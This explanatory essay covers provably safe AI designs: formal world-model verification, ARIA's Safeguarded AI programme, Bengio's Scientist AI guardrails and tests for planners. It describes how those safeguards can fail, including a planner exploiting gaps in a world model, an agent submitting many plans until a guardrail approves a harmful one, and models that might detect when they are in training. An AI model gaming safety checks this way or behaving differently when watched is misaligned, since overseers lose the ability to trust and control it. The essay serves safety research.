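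Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that a policy meets the specification for *n* steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For example, a robot might clean a hospital at night in shifts of 1,000 steps, with the specification that it injures nobody. If ε is one in 10,000, the formula gives 0.905, so the risk of an injury could be as high as 9.5% per shift. If ε is one in a million, the risk is at most 0.1%.

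Now suppose the world model covers people, trolleys and wet floors, but not chemical reactions. Engineers estimated ε from recordings in which the robot used one cleaning product at a time. The planner finds that it can clean a bathroom faster by using bleach and an acidic descaler together, but the mixture gives off chlorine gas. If the gas injures somebody on 5% of shifts, the real risk is 50 times the stated limit.

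The proof is correct, but it relies on a model in which the two liquids don't react, so a better verifier would prove the same thing. The formula is also correct, but ε at that step is far higher than estimated from the recordings, because the step never occurred in them. The safe-horizon result for imperfect world models has the same practical difficulty, because it depends on the model's worst error.

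Omissions like this have left real systems open to attack. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have hacked some formally verified computer systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Their definition of guaranteed safety requires the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, so the hospital robot wouldn't qualify, but its certificate would look the same as one for a robot that did.

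### Is the world too complicated to model?

The standard objection is that nobody can model the physical and social world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can use conservative assumptions where accurate prediction isn't possible. It can list everything a patient might do instead of predicting what the patient will do, and the verifier has to approve the robot's plan for every possibility. The model could likewise treat any untested mixture as possibly toxic. The robot would then work more slowly and use one product at a time. This is a good answer for hazards that somebody has thought of in general terms, but it doesn't help if the model has no variable for chemicals at all.

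They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. This argument seems weaker. The AI's model might exist only as unreadable weights, and they concede that a highly accurate model of human behaviour may not be interpretable. An attacker also needs accurate predictions only for the plan it carries out, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the verifier might approve. For example, the program that beat KataGo was poor at Go in general.

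Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model lets people read and dispute those assumptions. For example, a chemist who read the hospital robot's model might well ask about bleach.

"Harm" is just as hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about borderline cases, and that an easily measured substitute may stop tracking real harm once a system optimizes it. They suggest starting with narrow specifications, such as one for a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. A whole system's behaviour can also be easier to specify than that of its parts. For example, engineers can say what it means for a car to avoid collisions even if they can't define correct recognition of a pedestrian.

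For the errors that remain, they propose monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler backup controller if observations contradict the world model. The hospital robot would need a sensor that detects chlorine, and the warning might come only after someone had breathed the gas.

### What ARIA has changed

Dalrymple led an attempt to put these ideas into practice at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

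In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped the machine-learning part of the programme shortly before applications closed. Its leaders had come to expect that ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the abilities they had planned to fund. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that £18 million moved from that work to tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

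The planned tools would let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs in a shared database that accepts a theorem only if its proof passes a check. They would also handle certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. One kind gives every state a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for every unsafe state. If the number never rises on average from one step to the next, a system that starts at 0.001 has at most a 0.1% chance of ever becoming unsafe. This is because, if we stop each run when it becomes unsafe, the average number across all runs can't exceed 0.001, and every unsafe run contributes 1 to that average. A neural network can propose the numbers, since a small, trusted program checks them. But that program calculates the averages from the world model, so it would still miss the chlorine.

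Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program, like a game of Go, follows written rules. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in actual use. Most of what ARIA describes is still funded research and planned tools rather than finished systems with guarantees.

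In the revised plan, Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proving, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit carefully. The plan suggests that verification of scientific models, such as those of climate and epidemics, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, but a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about the disease.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

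Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has since developed a design that relies less on formal proof. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts and explains the world without pursuing goals in it. Bengio started a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and was still building the system in November 2026.

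The predictor's job is to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Instead of committing to one world model, it is meant to weigh many hypotheses by how well they explain the data *D*. Its estimate of the harm from an action *a* is an average over the hypotheses *h*:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid a, D)=\sum_h P(h\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid a,h).$$

In the hospital, the most likely hypothesis might be that the two cleaning products are harmless together. If the predictor gives 10% weight to the hypothesis that they produce a toxic gas, and that hypothesis implies a 50% chance of injury, the estimated risk is 5%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the plan. If no hypothesis includes the gas, the estimate is zero, as before. But a predictor trained on a large body of text would probably have learned that mixing bleach and acid produces a toxic gas, an advantage over a model that a few engineers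 wrote by hand.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out two ways to stop the predictor from acquiring goals. Its training data would distinguish "somebody claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Its training would also never reward it for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of such rewards with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose, then throws the game to make the prediction come true.

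Separate, readable code decides what to do with each prediction. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. The rule in the 2026 paper compares the log-odds of harm *H* with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if

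$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\ \ge\ \alpha,\qquad \operatorname{logit} p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the risk without the answer were 1%, the difference would be about 3.7, and a system with an α of 0.5 would easily withhold the answer. It would also withhold an answer that raised a risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, a difference of 0.69, but release one that raised a risk from 30% to 40%, a difference of 0.44. The released answer adds a hundred times as much risk as the withheld one. Designers can choose a different rule, but even a short, readable formula needs this kind of checking.

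### What LawZero has proved

The main result of the 2026 paper is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a chosen harm too far even with the guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into bands by how well they score on the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* the most that training can multiply that share. Then

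$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\,R.$$

The proof is that the dangerous share within each band is at most *CR*, so the average over the bands is too. The argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Suppose a harmful outcome requires 30 particular wrong answers, and an untrained predictor gives each with probability one half. About one in a billion predictors is then dangerous, and if training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, it stays below about one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because training never rewards harmful effects, but they assume a limit on *C* without proving one.

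One wrong answer is enough to cause the chlorine accident, and the paper excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes of that kind. It also measures safety by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, and leaves open whether the data reveal the relevant dangers. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm able to withstand optimization would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They say their argument doesn't need a perfect definition, because the predictor isn't trained to pursue or avoid harm. The guardrail can also use several interpretations of "harm", but it may still approve harms that none of them covers.

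The theorem doesn't cover agents built around the predictor, which is a more serious gap for explicit planners. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. A single harmful plan has a 0.1% chance of approval, but an agent that submits 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, if the errors are independent. This can happen even if the predictor is perfectly honest, just as KataGo was still playing to win while its adversary exploited its mistakes.

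LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. In one experiment listed among LawZero's research, researchers disturbed the internal activations of existing language models at one sentence, and the models could identify which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether such signals could help a model recognize that it is in training. This ability would matter to any safety case that relies on a system behaving the same way in training and in use, but the experiment didn't test a Scientist AI.

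### Should AI have goals?

In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) he was "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible. The next month, after Bengio spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, LeCun rejected "the whole premise" in a post, writing, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective" (reproduced in the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, 2026).

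They agree that large language models are unsafe, but LeCun blames the models' lack of objectives. Such models merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. LeCun proposes the objective-driven design with guardrails instead.

The disagreement is partly about words. Bengio's predictor has a training objective, to match the evidence, and people can write goals into the surrounding code. LeCun is right that a hospital robot needs a goal, but Bengio's design allows for one outside the predictor. Both designs need a learned model to predict harm and a written rule for acting on the prediction.

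LeCun's and Bengio's proposals differ more over how much protection the construction itself provides. LeCun writes that an objective-driven system "must" obey its guardrails by construction, but this holds only for the outcomes the system predicts. Bengio's proposal deals more directly with how to make such predictions honest, while LeCun's has the advantage that working planners exist, though the complete agent does not. Neither researcher has shown that the predictions of harm stay accurate when a strong planner searches for plans that pass the safety check.

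### Testing the plans that the planner chooses

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because a decision process comes between the prediction and the harm. In its example, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path, and a delay in carrying out the action leaves too little time to stop.

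The survey traces errors through six stages: observations, internal state, prediction, planning, action and feedback. It also separates evidence about the model from evidence about planning, behaviour and real operation. For a planner, this suggests testing the world model on the plans the search selects, at several search budgets, and counting how many approved plans violate the specification when carried out. Tian and colleagues ran a similar test for task success by executing plans from successive rounds of search.

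Another test would check whether a model has what the survey calls safety sufficiency, and not only task sufficiency. A model like MuZero's, for example, could ignore the broken vase. Engineers could show a model pairs of scenes that differ only in a hazard, such as whether the bucket already contains bleach, and check whether its predictions differ.

Such tests need many trials. If a robot completes *N* independent shifts without an injury, engineers can be 95% confident that the risk per shift is below about 3/*N*. They would need about 3,000 clean shifts to support a limit of one in a thousand, and about three million to support one in a million. The result would apply only to similar conditions and a similar planner. As an example of changing conditions, Dalrymple and colleagues describe drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

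A proof can cover millions of untried plans, but its conclusions are only as accurate as the model, so engineers also need to test the model. Simulated tests are weaker evidence if the simulator and the planner share a model. Wang and colleagues point out that the value of such a test depends on how independent the evaluator is from the system it evaluates. For example, if the hospital robot's model and the simulator both leave out chemical reactions, the robot would pass the simulated tests every time.

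### Whether a readable model is progress in itself

A readable world model would let an auditor check its predictions as well as the objective. On the Wall task, the auditor might have noticed that the model had the agent's speed wrong, whereas a readable objective alone would not have exposed the bad plans. That is progress, though somebody still has to find the error. Repairs are also easier to make and share. After a chlorine accident, investigators could see that the model left out chemical reactions, add them, and check every other robot that used the same model.

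The benefit depends on how much of the model people can compare with reality. A team can check a model of a DNA synthesizer or a small operating system fairly thoroughly. A model of a whole hospital might contain 10,000 assumptions, most of them written by AI. If 1% are wrong and reviewers catch nine in ten of those, ten errors remain, and one may be enough for a harmful plan to pass verification. A certificate could even make matters worse if the hospital stops looking for errors because of it.

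Scientist AI trades some of this readability for broader knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues put an earlier version of Bengio's approach at level 2 of their scale for world models, or level 4 if it passed further checks. The definition of harm would probably also be at level 2, since a trained predictor interprets it. People could read the question put to the predictor and some of its stated reasons, but not everything that produced the answer. Whether this improves on an ordinary learned critic depends on training that nobody has yet demonstrated.

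Partial guarantees can still be useful. A hospital could reasonably let a verified robot choose its own route at night while requiring a person to approve any combination of chemicals the robot hasn't used before.
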